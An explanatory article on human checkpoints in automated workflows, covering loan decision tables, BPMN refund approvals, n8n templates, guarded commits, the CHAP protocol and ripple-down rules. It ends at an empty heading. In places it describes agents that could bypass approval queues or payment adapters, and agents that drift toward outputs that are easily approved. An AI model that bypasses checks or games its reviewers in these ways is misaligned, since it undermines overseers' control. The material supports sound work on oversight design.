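# Human checkpoints in automated decision workflows, and how human grades change the procedure

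## What a checkpoint is and what a grade does

A decision workflow is a sequence of steps that a machine can run to take a case from input to decision or action. Banks use such workflows to process loan applications, and software companies use them to let AI agents change code. The procedure is the set of instructions that governs the steps, which may be rules, a diagram, a manual or a prompt for a language model. Organisations usually keep some of the judgement for people. A checkpoint is a point where the workflow calls for a person's judgement, before or after an action, and the reviewer is the person who decides there.

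### A loan request from arrival to decision

The Object Management Group (OMG) is a consortium that publishes standards for business software. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation, v1.5*, a standard for writing decisions in a form that software can run, follows a loan request through a workflow of this kind. An online form collects the applicant's details. Software works out a risk category and checks whether the applicant can afford the instalments. Based on the results, it refuses the request at once, buys a credit bureau report, or continues without one. It then applies routing rules to accept, decline or refer the request. A referred case goes to a credit officer, who reads the applicant's supporting documents and decides.

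OMG's *Decision Model and Notation 1.1*, an earlier version, prints the rules as tables, so anyone can work through a case by hand. The sample applicant is 51, married, employed and new to the bank, and wants $100,000 over 36 months at 8% interest. The scorecard gives 48 points for age, 45 for being married and 45 for having a job, a total of 138. Anything above 130 counts as very low risk. Existing repayments and expenses leave $4,500 of a monthly income of $10,000. The procedure counts 80% of that, or $3,600, for a very low risk applicant. This covers the monthly instalment and fee, which total about $3,154, so the procedure returns "accept" without anyone reviewing the application.

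If the applicant is single and nothing else changes, the 45 points for marriage become 25, the total falls to 118, and the risk category becomes medium. The procedure then counts only 70% of the spare income, or $3,150. This leaves the applicant $3.64 a month short, so the software declines the request, again without a person looking at it. If the single applicant asks for $80,000 instead, the instalment is affordable, so the bank buys a credit report, which shows a score of 570. That score makes the applicant high risk, so the software refers the request to a person. Only this version of the request reaches the checkpoint. Passing a case from the software to a person is called escalation.

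OMG specifies the logic of every automated step but not of the officer's step, which it calls "Adjudication". For that step, the model records only a question (should the bank accept this application?), two allowed answers, and the information the officer takes into account. OMG also gives the imaginary bank a target of handling at least 90% of loans without an officer by the end of the year.

An officer who later reopened the $3.64 refusal and granted the loan would be overriding the machine, which means replacing its decision. Only marking the refusal as wrong would be a grade, a person's recorded assessment of an output. A grade can be a pass or fail, a score, a preference between two outputs, a correction or a written critique.

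### Four places to put the reviewer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for the reviewer's position. A person is "in the loop" when approving each decision, "on the loop" when monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, and "over the loop" when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. A slightly different division is more useful for the loan desk, because checking every finished case takes much more work than checking a few.

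**Approval before every action.** An officer reads each application before the bank answers. Only this arrangement lets a person stop any bad decision before it takes effect, including an irreversible one. But every applicant has to wait for the officer, and the officer's attention declines as requests pile up, which is called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it among people who supervise AI agents and must keep approving prompts for the agent to continue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of such prompts. Most of the approved prompts are probably for safe commands.

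Even a fresh reviewer can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: overlooking a problem the system did not flag, and acting on wrong advice. The effect seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Requiring a signature on every case therefore protects less than it appears to on a diagram, and adding more signatures may weaken that protection further.

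**Approval of exceptions only.** In the loan example, officers review only the cases that the rules mark as doubtful, and everyone else gets an immediate answer. Officers can therefore prevent harm only in the cases referred to them. The applicant who fell $3.64 short never reached an officer, because the procedure treats all unaffordable loans as clear refusals. The arrangement also weakens officers' skills over time. Mitchell and colleagues discuss what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more a system handles, the more its operator's skill and grasp of the situation fade, and the less prepared the operator is for a hard case. An officer who sees only the hardest tenth of loans no longer learns from the rest what an ordinary application looks like.

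With **review of every case afterwards**, the bank acts at once and an officer reads each file later, so nobody waits. The reviewer cannot prevent the first harm but can reverse it and stop a faulty rule from repeating it. The value of this depends on what can be undone. A bank can still grant a loan it wrongly refused if the applicant has not gone elsewhere, but money paid to a fraudster is mostly gone. Reviewing the files takes about as many hours as prior approval would, though grouping helps somewhat. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the person the whole batch of changes, so that the person can judge related actions together.

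**Reviewing a sample** of decisions is the least expensive arrangement. It shows how often the procedure goes wrong, but it doesn't prevent errors for most individual applicants. Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, the rulebook for lenders who sell mortgages to the American company, requires lenders to select closed loans for review at least monthly and to finish the process, from selection through review, rebuttal and reporting, within 90 days. The selection must include both random files and files chosen at the lender's discretion. Lenders find more problems in the files they choose, because they have a reason to suspect them, but only the random files allow an estimate for all the loans. Small samples can miss many errors. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of including no wrong decisions.

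An organisation can place human checkpoints differently for different decisions, and it makes sense to sort the decisions by how bad and how lasting a mistake would be. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* grades federal government decisions this way on four levels, from impacts that are "reversible and brief" to ones that are "irreversible and perpetual". Under its 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025, a system may make lower-level decisions without direct human involvement, but higher-level decisions need "specific human intervention points" and a person must make the final decision.

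### Why the officer's step has no rules

A bank might leave the officer's step blank because nobody has written it yet, or because the officers could not write it if asked. In the second case, the officers may be relying on tacit judgement, which is what an expert does reliably but cannot fully state as rules. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the fact that he can say he knows how to ride a bicycle but cannot tell how he keeps his balance. He may have no idea how he does it, or "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea", and still ride well. His explanation is that the rider attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the many small movements that make it up. A rider who turned full attention to those movements would lose the smooth coordination between them. The better-known phrase, "we can know more than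 we can tell", is from his *The Tacit Dimension*.

Polanyi accepts that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and this can help in training. An observer can write down a rule telling cyclists to steer towards the side on which the bicycle is tipping, but a person who has only read the rule still cannot ride. The learner has to work out how to act on the instruction, and in Polanyi's account, what they discover in doing so is the part the teacher was unable to tell them. He says the same of medicine, where a textbook list of symptoms is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside.

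The remark about wrong ideas is the most troublesome part for anyone who wants to turn a credit officer's judgement into steps. If a good cyclist can hold a false theory of cycling, a good officer can give a false account of why one loan looked safe and another did not. Officers' decisions and their comments are therefore separate evidence, and a procedure built from the comments could do worse than the officers who wrote them. OMG includes an entry for "Credit officer experience", described as the officers' collected wisdom, kept in a best-practice wiki. On Polanyi's view, such a wiki is worth having but will always be incomplete.

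### A decision about one case and evidence about the rules

When the officer approves the applicant with a credit score of 570, the decision settles one loan. The bank can also record the decision and consider it alongside others to judge whether the procedure should change. A decision that is good enough for settling the loan may be poor evidence about whether to change the procedure.

In a hypothetical year at the same bank, the rules refer anyone with a credit score under 580 to officers, who approve 90% of applicants scoring between 560 and 580. This could mean that the threshold is too strict and should drop to 560, or that the officers have stopped reading the files. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat tired approvals as proof of success when training an AI system, the system can drift towards whatever gets approved quickly, such as confident summaries and plans that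 are easy to skim, which make careful review less likely the next time. They present this as a risk that follows from how such systems learn, and do not report having measured it. To test whether reviewers are paying attention, they propose planting known errors and counting how many get through.

A second problem with the bank's evidence is that officers give answers only on referred cases. The people turned away by the affordability rule never reach an officer, so the answers can't show that the rule is too harsh. If the bank learned only from its checkpoint, it would keep refining how it treats doubtful cases but would not correct its mistakes in cases the rules decide without referral. The random sample is useful because it includes those cases.

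Even attentive officers may disagree with one another, and then the bank has to ask whose judgement the procedure should follow. The usual measure of agreement between graders is kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula, which goes back to Jacob Cohen:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

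Suppose two officers judge the same 100 files separately. Both accept 70, both decline 10, and they disagree on the other 20, with each officer accepting ten that the other declines. Observed agreement is 0.80. Each officer accepts 80% of files, so if they decided at random at that rate, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both would decline 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 80% agreement in this case is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

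The correction matters most where nearly every answer is the same. Two reviewers who each approved 97% of cases at random would agree on about 94% of them, with a kappa of zero. Kappa also depends on how "chance" is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, including one in which each grader tosses a fair coin. Under that definition, chance agreement for the two officers is 0.5 and their kappa rises to 0.6 on the same files. Kappa doesn't measure whether the graders are right, so two officers with the same mistaken prejudice against self-employed applicants could score a perfect 1.

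### What writing the steps down gains and loses

Written steps have an advantage over the officer's judgement because other people can inspect them. In *DMNFTF 22*, a fault report on a draft of the OMG standard, Hallmark (2013) pointed out that the tables in the loan example required higher scores of existing customers than of new ones, which was probably the reverse of the intended rule. The fix was to swap "true" and "false" in one column, but this seems to have left a smaller oddity. In the tables of version 1.1, an existing customer who scores under 80 is refused, while a new customer with the same score counts as high risk and may still reach an officer. Some bank might want that difference, but either way anyone can find it by reading the tables. The software will also treat the same application the same way each time, which nobody can guarantee of a person.

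Problems arise in cases the author did not think of. The same scorecard accepts ages from 18 to 120, but its four employment entries (unemployed, employed, self-employed and student) do not include retired. If a clerk enters a married 70-year-old pensioner as unemployed, she scores 108 (medium risk), while the same woman in work would score 138 (very low risk). An officer would see at once that being retired is different from being unemployed, but retirement is not a ground for referral, so the officer may never see her case.

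A checkpoint is supposed to catch such cases, but the rule for when to call a person is also a written step, with the same author and the same blind spots. Giving the machine more freedom does not remove the problem. AI agents can attempt cases that no table covers because they can work without step-by-step instructions. For the same reason, Mitchell and colleagues observe, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take or every way it might fail. Whoever places the checkpoints therefore knows even less about what could go wrong than the author of the loan tables did.

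## Approval steps in workflow files: BPMN, n8n and newer agent formats

OMG's decision standard leaves the officer's step in the loan example almost blank. OMG's companion standard, Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), covers the steps around a decision, including where the software stops for a person and what it does next. Analysts draw a BPMN procedure as a flowchart, and their tools save it as a text file that a program called a workflow engine can run.

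### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that a lamp arrived damaged and asks for $100 back. An AI agent reads the message, looks up the order and proposes a $100 refund. The engine then consults a decision table in Decision Model and Notation (DMN), the format of the loan tables:

| Rule | Refund | Customer's refunds in the past 90 days | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
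| 1 | up to $50 | 2 or fewer | pay |
| 2 | up to $50 | 3 or more | supervisor |
| 3 | over $50, up to $500 | any number | supervisor |
| 4 | over $500 | any number | manager |

Each row is a rule, and the engine looks for the row whose conditions all hold. DMN's "hit policy" setting determines what happens when several rows match. This table uses the "unique" policy, which allows each case to match at most one row, so any overlap is a mistake in the table. The customer has had one earlier refund, so the $100 request falls under rule 3 and goes to a supervisor. The shop would have paid a $40 refund without human review. If the agent left the amount blank, no row would match and the table would return nothing, so the surrounding workflow file needs a path for that case.

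Cut down to the lines that matter here, the supervisor's part of the BPMN file looks like this:

```xml
<userTask id="review" name="Review refund">
  <ioSpecification>
    <dataInput name="customer message and photo"/>
    <dataInput name="order history"/>
    <dataInput name="proposed refund"/>
    <dataOutput name="answer" itemSubjectRef="approveChangeReject"/>
  </ioSpecification>
  <potentialOwner>
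    <resourceRef>refundSupervisors</resourceRef>
  </potentialOwner>
</userTask>

<boundaryEvent id="noAnswer" attachedToRef="review" cancelActivity="true">
  <timerEventDefinition>
    <timeDuration>PT24H</timeDuration>
  </timerEventDefinition>
</boundaryEvent>
<sequenceFlow sourceRef="noAnswer" targetRef="managerReview"/>

<exclusiveGateway id="routeAnswer" default="toRefusal"/>
<sequenceFlow sourceRef="routeAnswer" targetRef="payRefund">
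  <conditionExpression>answer = "approve"</conditionExpression>
</sequenceFlow>
<sequenceFlow sourceRef="routeAnswer" targetRef="refundTable">
  <conditionExpression>answer = "change"</conditionExpression>
</sequenceFlow>
<sequenceFlow id="toRefusal" sourceRef="routeAnswer" targetRef="explainRefusal"/>
```

A user task is a step that a person performs through software. When the run reaches it, the engine puts the case on a work list and waits. The `dataInput` lines list the evidence. The `dataOutput` line names the answer, which a definition elsewhere in the file limits to "approve", "change" or "reject". Any member of the group under `potentialOwner` may take the case. BPMN doesn't specify the screen layout, which each engine's maker decides, so with the same file one product could show the supervisor the customer's photo directly and another could put it behind a link.

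The boundary event attaches a 24-hour timer (`PT24H`) to the task. When the time runs out, the engine starts a task for a manager and, because of `cancelActivity="true"`, withdraws the supervisor's task. With `false`, both tasks would stay open, and the shop could pay twice if both people approved.

An exclusive gateway sends the run down exactly one path. If the supervisor approves the refund, the engine pays it. If she changes the amount, the case goes back to the decision table. For example, if she offers $50 because the lamp still works, rule 1 applies and the engine pays. If she raised the refund to $600, rule 4 would send it to a manager, so she can't use an edit to exceed her own authority. But if she changed it to $80, rule 3 would send the case back to the supervisors and she might have to approve her own change, which is a flaw in the design. Any other answer takes the default path,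 and the engine pays nothing.

### What every checkpoint must specify

The refund file settles six matters, and a checkpoint in any other format has to settle them too.

| Matter | In the refund file | If the author leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | rules 2 to 4 of the table | the software calls nobody, or calls someone for everything |
| Evidence shown | message, photo, order history, proposed refund | the reviewer repeats the agent's search or takes its word |
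| Who may decide | refund supervisors | the case belongs to nobody in particular |
| Permitted answers | approve, change, reject | the reviewer writes a comment that the software can't act on |
| Meaning of silence | after 24 hours, a manager decides | the run waits forever, or goes ahead unapproved |
| How the run resumes | pay, check the new amount, or refuse | an answer arrives and nothing happens |

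Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives a similar list for escalations: a named owner, the evidence, the available verdicts, what stops in the meantime, and the event that restarts it. She writes that a flag without these is "only a notification". She also asks how the system will reject stale approvals, which the refund file doesn't address. If the customer's bank reverses the charge while the case is waiting for the supervisor, approving the refund would still make the shop return the money a second time.

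An approval request's evidence and wording matter as much as its routing. Jarmak requires her agents to ask a question she can answer in one line, and to include the options, a recommendation and the reason the system can't decide alone. She has not measured whether this saves her any attention.

### Leaving the order of steps open

Someone investigating a disputed refund may look at the photo, ask the courier, write to the customer or check earlier claims in any order, and may repeat or skip some of these steps. BPMN represents such work as an ad-hoc sub-process, drawn as a box with a tilde. The modeller lists the activities inside the box but does not have to connect them with arrows, and whoever does the work chooses what to do next. A setting controls whether several activities may run at once. The engine checks a completion condition each time an activity finishes, and ends the sub-process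 when the condition is met. For the refund, the condition might be that the file contains a finding on who caused the damage.

An engine could let an AI agent make these choices instead of a person, though whether agents do better with open or fixed steps has to be tested. The checkpoint still needs a fixed place. If "pay refund" is a loose activity in the box, nothing in the file ensures that anyone reviews the case before the agent pays. The shop can prevent this by putting the payment after both the box and the supervisor's task. The agent can then investigate in any order, but the supervisor must review the case before the refund is paid.

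### How often a person stands between a model and an action

The refund file shows that a few dozen lines can define a fairly complete checkpoint. To find out how often people write one, *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined public templates for n8n, a platform on which users build workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. After duplicates were removed, the sample contained 6,003 templates that used a language model and had at least two working steps.

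The researchers wrote a program that reads each template's file and sorts the steps into types. Steps that use an outside service, such as sending an email, count as external actions. A step counts as human control only if it is a dedicated approval step or contains an explicit phrase such as "wait for approval". Words like "review" or "confirm" don't count, because they often describe the task itself. The program then follows the connections forward from every language model step, for up to six steps, and records what lies between the model and any external action. It labels the whole workflow human-gated if at least one path includes a human control step.

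Only 167 workflows (2.78%) received that label. The model's output reached an external action through rules or automatic checks in 2,509 workflows (41.80%) and directly in 1,592 (26.52%), for a combined 68.32%. In most of the rest, the program found no route from the model to an external action. Among the workflows where the model's output could reach an external action, about 3.9% had a person on at least one path.

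The true share could be lower, because a workflow with one approved path and five unapproved ones counts as human-gated. It could also be higher, because an author can build an approval from an ordinary chat message and a waiting step, which the program might classify as plain logic. Tang and colleagues describe a template that writes replies to incoming email and saves them as drafts in Gmail. Someone must press "send" before anything goes out, but that checkpoint is outside the file. By the study's definition, saving the draft would seem to count as an external action without a person. The researchers also checked 200 workflows by hand and report that the program had read the paths correctly. If those 200 were typical, only five or six contained an approval, too few to show how often the program misses one.

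Not every workflow needs an approval step, and the count doesn't distinguish a summary posted to a team's chat channel from a payment. Text generation was the most common use of the models, at 31% of workflows, and much of it may be harmless. The study therefore shows that approval steps are rare in public templates, but not how many templates are dangerous without one.

Workflow authors can build a full checkpoint on the platform. In the template *Production AI Playbook: Human Oversight*, an agent improves a text submitted through a form, and the workflow sends an approval request by Slack or email. The workflow publishes the text if it is approved, goes to a separate step if it is rejected, and passes the case to a manager if the request times out, much as in the refund file.

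A second template, for invoices, shows which errors the large rule-based group can catch and which it can miss. It extracts text from an uploaded invoice, and a language model picks out the vendor and amounts. Code then repairs the model's formatting, looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person on Slack, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks find malformed, duplicate or inconsistent data but don't compare the result with the invoice itself. If the model misread $1,800 as $1,300 but formatted it correctly, the mistake could pass every check and never reach the person.

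Counting was difficult partly because the researchers had to infer from names and settings which steps involve judgement. *Workflow as Knowledge* (Quinto, Rozzi and Zanitti, 2026) proposes a format that would make this explicit. A workflow's author would mark fixed computation as `derive` and a language model's judgement as `infer`, and the system would store each human approval as its own type of record. The proposal is conceptual and leaves building and testing the format to future work.

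### Approval steps that don't hold

A workflow file describes what should happen, and practice can differ. The n8n templates are public examples, many of them probably tutorials, while companies keep most working files private. Even a company's own file doesn't show how long its supervisors look at a refund, whether the 24-hour timer ever runs out, or whether staff can issue payments another way.

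Jarmak found such a gap in her own system, where she had built an approval queue to reserve certain decisions for people. When components were missing, scripts could bypass the step that should have waited for her. The system also built commands without validating them, which made it less certain that the command that ran matched the proposal on her screen. In another of her systems, a check was supposed to require proof of a fault before an agent could change the code, but it blocked nothing when one program was missing from the machine. She does not estimate how common such failures are.

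Jarmak proposes testing an approval step by breaking it in a contained environment. The team removes each component the step depends on, then tries rejections, timeouts, outdated approvals and alternative routes, and checks whether the action still goes through. It also checks whether the reviewer could see the relevant evidence and had a real choice. Jarmak takes these criteria from a theoretical framework for human oversight and says the research behind them is thin, with no strong evidence that any general test of human gates works.

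### Guarded commits: no payment without a matching approval

A queue can fail in this way when the agent has the power to act without the reviewer's answer. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose taking that power away from the agent. Their main example is an AI agent that wants to merge code into a protected project. Applied to the lamp, their method would work like this:

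1. When the run starts, a program separate from the agent fixes the version of the refund policy that applies. It also notes the current end of the ledger, a record to which the system can add entries but in which it can't change old ones.
2. A validator checks every path in the plan that leads to payment. If a branch for damaged goods skips the supervisor, the plan fails.
3. The supervisor sees a saved snapshot of the evidence. The system computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content.
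4. The supervisor approves, edits or rejects. The ledger entry records who decided, with what authority, when, under which policy and on what evidence. If she cuts the refund to $50, the entry includes fingerprints of the $100 proposal, of her edit and of the resulting $50 refund.
5. An adapter, the only program with the key to the payment service, compares the pending payment with the entry. It pays only if the run passed through the right kind of approval, the policy is still the one from step 1, and the payment matches the fingerprint of what the supervisor approved. Otherwise it blocks the payment.

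If the agent changes the amount to $60 after the approval, the fingerprints no longer match and the adapter blocks the payment. If the payment service fails halfway, the adapter retries with a code derived from the ledger entry, so that the service can recognise a repeated request. This prevents a double payment only if the service supports such codes.

The design depends on keeping the key out of the agent's reach. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's credentials within reach, so an agent could bypass the adapter. The proposal also assumes that the adapter, the ledger service, the validator and the program that fixes the policy can be trusted.

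The system may reuse an earlier approval if the policy is the same, the evidence matches after minor formatting cleanup, and the earlier reviewer's authority is still sufficient. It must write a new ledger entry each time. An organisation can also write rules that let certain cases skip review, such as code changes that touch only documentation.

The researchers tested parts of this on paper plans and old records. They gave the validator 999 artificial plans, some of them with a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval, or an approval on only some paths. It accepted every sound plan and rejected every faulty one. They also converted 271,035 public records of human review into ledger entries and calculated how many reviews the system could have skipped, and how often its decision would have differed from the person's:

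| Records | Number | Skipped by reuse | Different decision | Skipped by reuse and rules | Different decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by agents | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Wikipedia translations | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The percentages of differing decisions are shares of all records, so they understate how often decisions differed among the records that skipped review. The translation rule skipped review for short, low-risk passages that used the right terms and kept their structure, but it didn't check whether the sentences read well. It saved another 8.2% of reviews, but in about 63% of those, the system's decision differed from the reviewer's. A keyword search could classify only 13.8% of these disagreements. In those cases, reviewers had smoothed awkward sentences, moved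 phrases and replaced terms.

Because each ledger entry records the rule behind a skipped review, the researchers could trace the extra disagreement to this one rule. An organisation can also use these records to improve its procedure by turning corrections that reviewers make repeatedly into automatic checks. But Bindschaedler and colleagues insist that agreement with past reviewers is not enough to justify skipping review. Whoever writes the rule must also state which cases it covers and which errors its checks would miss.

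None of this tests the main claim about the design, that an agent can't act without approval. The researchers did not try to break through an adapter or compare a live system with existing approval tools. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the reuse figures show only how often similar cases recurred. The method also does nothing about reviewers' own error rates. A valid entry can record a bad decision, because a supervisor who approves without reading leaves the same kind of record as one who studied the photo.

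### CHAP: recording what the reviewer changed and why

The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) of the company Brightbeam AI, defines a common format for the messages that people and agents exchange over a task. It pays more attention than BPMN to the content of the reviewer's answer. An approval, a rejection and an edit are separate message types, and each goes into a log. CHAP calls an edit an override. For the lamp, the main part of the record might be:

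```json
{
  "method": "decide.override",
  "diff": [{"op": "replace", "path": "/refund", "value": 50}],
  "rationale": "The lamp still works; only the shade is damaged.",
  "tags": ["amount-lowered"],
  "intent_preserved": false
}
```

The `diff` states what changed, so nobody has to compare two versions. The rationale explains why, and the tags let the shop count similar edits. The last line records whether the reviewer kept the agent's decision but expressed it better (`true`) or replaced it with another (`false`). Shahid and colleagues want to separate these edits because they call for different fixes. Many `true` edits suggest that the agent decides well but writes badly, while many `false` edits suggest a problem with its decisions.

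The distinction is useful but depends on the reviewer. CHAP doesn't define where rewording ends and a new decision begins, and two supervisors could label the cut to $50 differently. When *chap-ag2*, a package that connects CHAP to the agent framework AG2, records decisions that people made in other software, it counts an edit as a rewording unless the programmer sets otherwise. If the programmer keeps this default, the statistics will make the agent's judgement look better than it is. Shahid and colleagues warn against treating overrides as automatically correct, since reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent.

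CHAP also lets people and agents send a message to abstain, with categories such as insufficient evidence, a conflict between policies, or a decision beyond their authority. In many systems, a supervisor who feels unable to judge a refund doesn't answer, and the log looks the same as if she were on holiday. In *chap-ag2*, when a person abstains on an action the agent proposes, the action doesn't run and the agent receives the person's note. If the person doesn't respond by the deadline, the action doesn't run either, and the software withdraws the request so that a late approval can't take effect. For small questions in the middle of a task, the protocol allows silence to count as an answer, but the agent must state the default answer and the deadline in advance.

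The package's release notes also describe an earlier fault in what reviewers were shown. AG2 agents can send a message that contains no text, only a request to use a tool. Earlier versions of *chap-ag2* showed reviewers only the text, so they saw nothing for such a message, and approving it ran the tool. Version 0.3.5 shows the tool and its settings, and blocks approval requests for empty messages.

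CHAP defines three modes that set how much review an agent gets. In shadow mode, the system records the agent's output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode, the output can be delivered, but a person reviews every result. In production mode, the organisation's policy determines which results need review, perhaps a sample plus all high-risk cases. Shahid and colleagues suggest promoting an agent based on evidence such as how often people override or reject its work and whether there were serious incidents. Their sample procedure also requires a person to sign off. They leave the thresholds to each organisation. As at the loan desk, though, few overrides may only mean that reviewers are inattentive, in which case promotion would reduce review further.

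No organisation appears to have reported using CHAP in its daily work. Shahid and colleagues describe the June 2026 version as a draft fit for experiments and early pilots, and list trials in different sectors among the work still to do. AIODP's *Brightbeam AI open-sources CHAP* (2026) announced the release without naming any users. Brightbeam has published seven CHAP packages for Python, most of which connect it to popular agent frameworks, and a separate tool that turns corrections into proposed rules for a named person to approve. The specification's appendix gives an invented example of a developer who traces 22 of 31 mistaken code warnings to a single pattern and rewrites the instructions accordingly, but whether structured overrides improve an agent in practice is still untested.

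## A pathology laboratory where each correction became a rule

CHAP's designers hope organisations will use reviewers' corrections to improve their procedures. A hospital laboratory in Sydney did this in the early 1990s with much simpler software. A program wrote comments on blood test results, a pathologist checked the comments, and each correction could become a new rule in the program. The computer scientist Paul Compton and his colleagues had developed this method, called ripple-down rules, after years of trouble with rules that experts supplied in interviews.

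### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually written as if-then rules. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, used such rules to diagnose infections. To get the rules, a "knowledge engineer" questioned a specialist, wrote down the answers as rules and tried them on cases. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes this work for PUFF, a program that interpreted breathing tests at a San Francisco medical centre. The engineers used 100 cases to draw 55 rules from one lung specialist, who was sometimes surprised or frustrated by the gaps and contradictions in the rules. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match. The specialist spent less than 50 hours on the project.

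Much like Polanyi, Feigenbaum thought that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", but he was confident that a careful second person could bring this knowledge out. The work was slow and held back the building of expert systems, so he called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) lists three causes: experts may be unavailable, unwilling or unable to explain what they know.

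Keeping a large set of rules correct was harder than collecting the first few dozen. *Advanced Information Systems* notes that when a clinician disagreed with MYCIN, the rule responsible was hard to find, and a second program, TEIRESIAS, had to help. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers, grew to 6,200 rules, many of which needed frequent changes. In programs like these, one rule's result can trigger another rule, so a change that fixes one case may break others.

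Compton met the same problem with GARVAN-ES1, a program that commented on thyroid tests at Sydney's Garvan Institute from 1984. It reached about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and became difficult to maintain. Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, blame the way experts explain their decisions. They argue that experts never report how they reached a decision, but justify why it is correct, in a way that depends on the context. A pathologist might tell a student that one hormone level shows an underactive thyroid, but tell a colleague comparing two patients that the important difference is their tablets. Each explanation is good enough in its context, but causes problems when an engineer stores it as a general rule.

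"Never" is a strong conclusion to draw from maintaining one program. The method depends only on the weaker claim that a reason given for one case may not hold for others.

### From a rejected comment to an exception

Ripple-down rules therefore ask the expert for a reason only when a case has gone wrong, and use the reason only in that context. In the original version, which gives one comment per report, the process works like this:

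1. The software starts from a default, usually "no comment", and works through the rules. The last rule that fits supplies the comment.
2. The pathologist reads the comment. If it is right, the rules stay as they are.
3. If it is wrong, the pathologist enters the correct comment.
4. The software retrieves the earlier case that led to the faulty rule, known as the rule's cornerstone case, and lists how the new case differs from it.
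5. The pathologist picks one or more differences that justify the new comment.
6. The software turns those differences into a new rule and attaches it to the faulty rule as an exception. It stores the new case as the new rule's cornerstone. The old rule stays unchanged.

Suppose the laboratory receives two thyroid results. TSH is a hormone that stimulates the thyroid, and a high level usually means the gland is producing too little thyroxine.

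| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| TSH | high | high |
| Thyroxine in the blood | low | normal |
| Patient | woman, 52 | man, 47 |
| Takes thyroxine tablets | no | yes |

The pathologist wrote rule 1 for case A: if TSH is high, the comment is "Suggests an underactive thyroid." When case B arrives, the software prints the same comment. The pathologist rejects it, because this patient is already receiving treatment and his doctor needs to know about the dose. The software shows case A beside case B, and the pathologist picks "takes thyroxine tablets" from the differences. The rules now look like this:

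```
Rule 0: always                          -> no comment
  except Rule 1: TSH is high            -> "Suggests an underactive thyroid."
    except Rule 2: takes thyroxine      -> "Dose may be too low, or the patient

may be missing tablets."
```

Case A still gets its old comment. A patient who takes thyroxine and has a normal TSH never reaches rule 2, because rule 1 doesn't apply. The pathologist didn't have to think about such patients when writing the exception, or know how many other rules there were.

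The software checks that the chosen feature separates the two cases, but not that it makes medical sense. If the pathologist had picked "male", the software would have accepted it. Women on thyroxine would still get the wrong comment, and untreated men would get a warning about tablets they don't take. Even a sensible feature can introduce errors, because the software compares the new case with only one stored case. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that a new exception can spoil cases that the old rule handled correctly. They mention computer scientist Brian Gaines's suggestion to store every case and check new rules against them all.

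### Four years at St Vincent's Hospital

The first such system in routine use was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, it ran from 1991 to 1995. Before PEIRS, the laboratory could automate only very generic comments, such as one triggered by a value outside the normal range. For anything more specific, a pathologist had to choose from a bank of comments or write one.

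The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, about 100 of them with comments. A pathologist checked every comment that PEIRS produced. The system had about 200 rules before it went into use and eventually had about 2,000. A doctor training in chemical pathology built them without a programmer's help. In one nine-month period, a staff pathologist added more than 950 rules as part of their ordinary duties. *Ripple down rules* (Compton, Edwards and colleagues, 1992) describes building the system as a minor daily task of correcting wrong interpretations.

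PEIRS gained about 1,800 rules in four years, a little over one a day. This rate doesn't measure how often its comments were wrong, because some rules covered reports that previously had no comment, and a busy pathologist may have let poor comments through. *Industrial Applications* doesn't report PEIRS's accuracy or how long each rule took to add. The record shows that a laboratory could keep using the method, but not how good the comments were.

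PEIRS could reach only one conclusion per report. If a patient had two unrelated problems, the pathologist needed a combined comment and had to re-enter much of the same knowledge for other combinations. This duplication limited how many kinds of test the system could cover. The hospital stopped using PEIRS when it installed a new information system that could not send cases to the program and receive comments back.

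### From one hospital to 28 million reports a year

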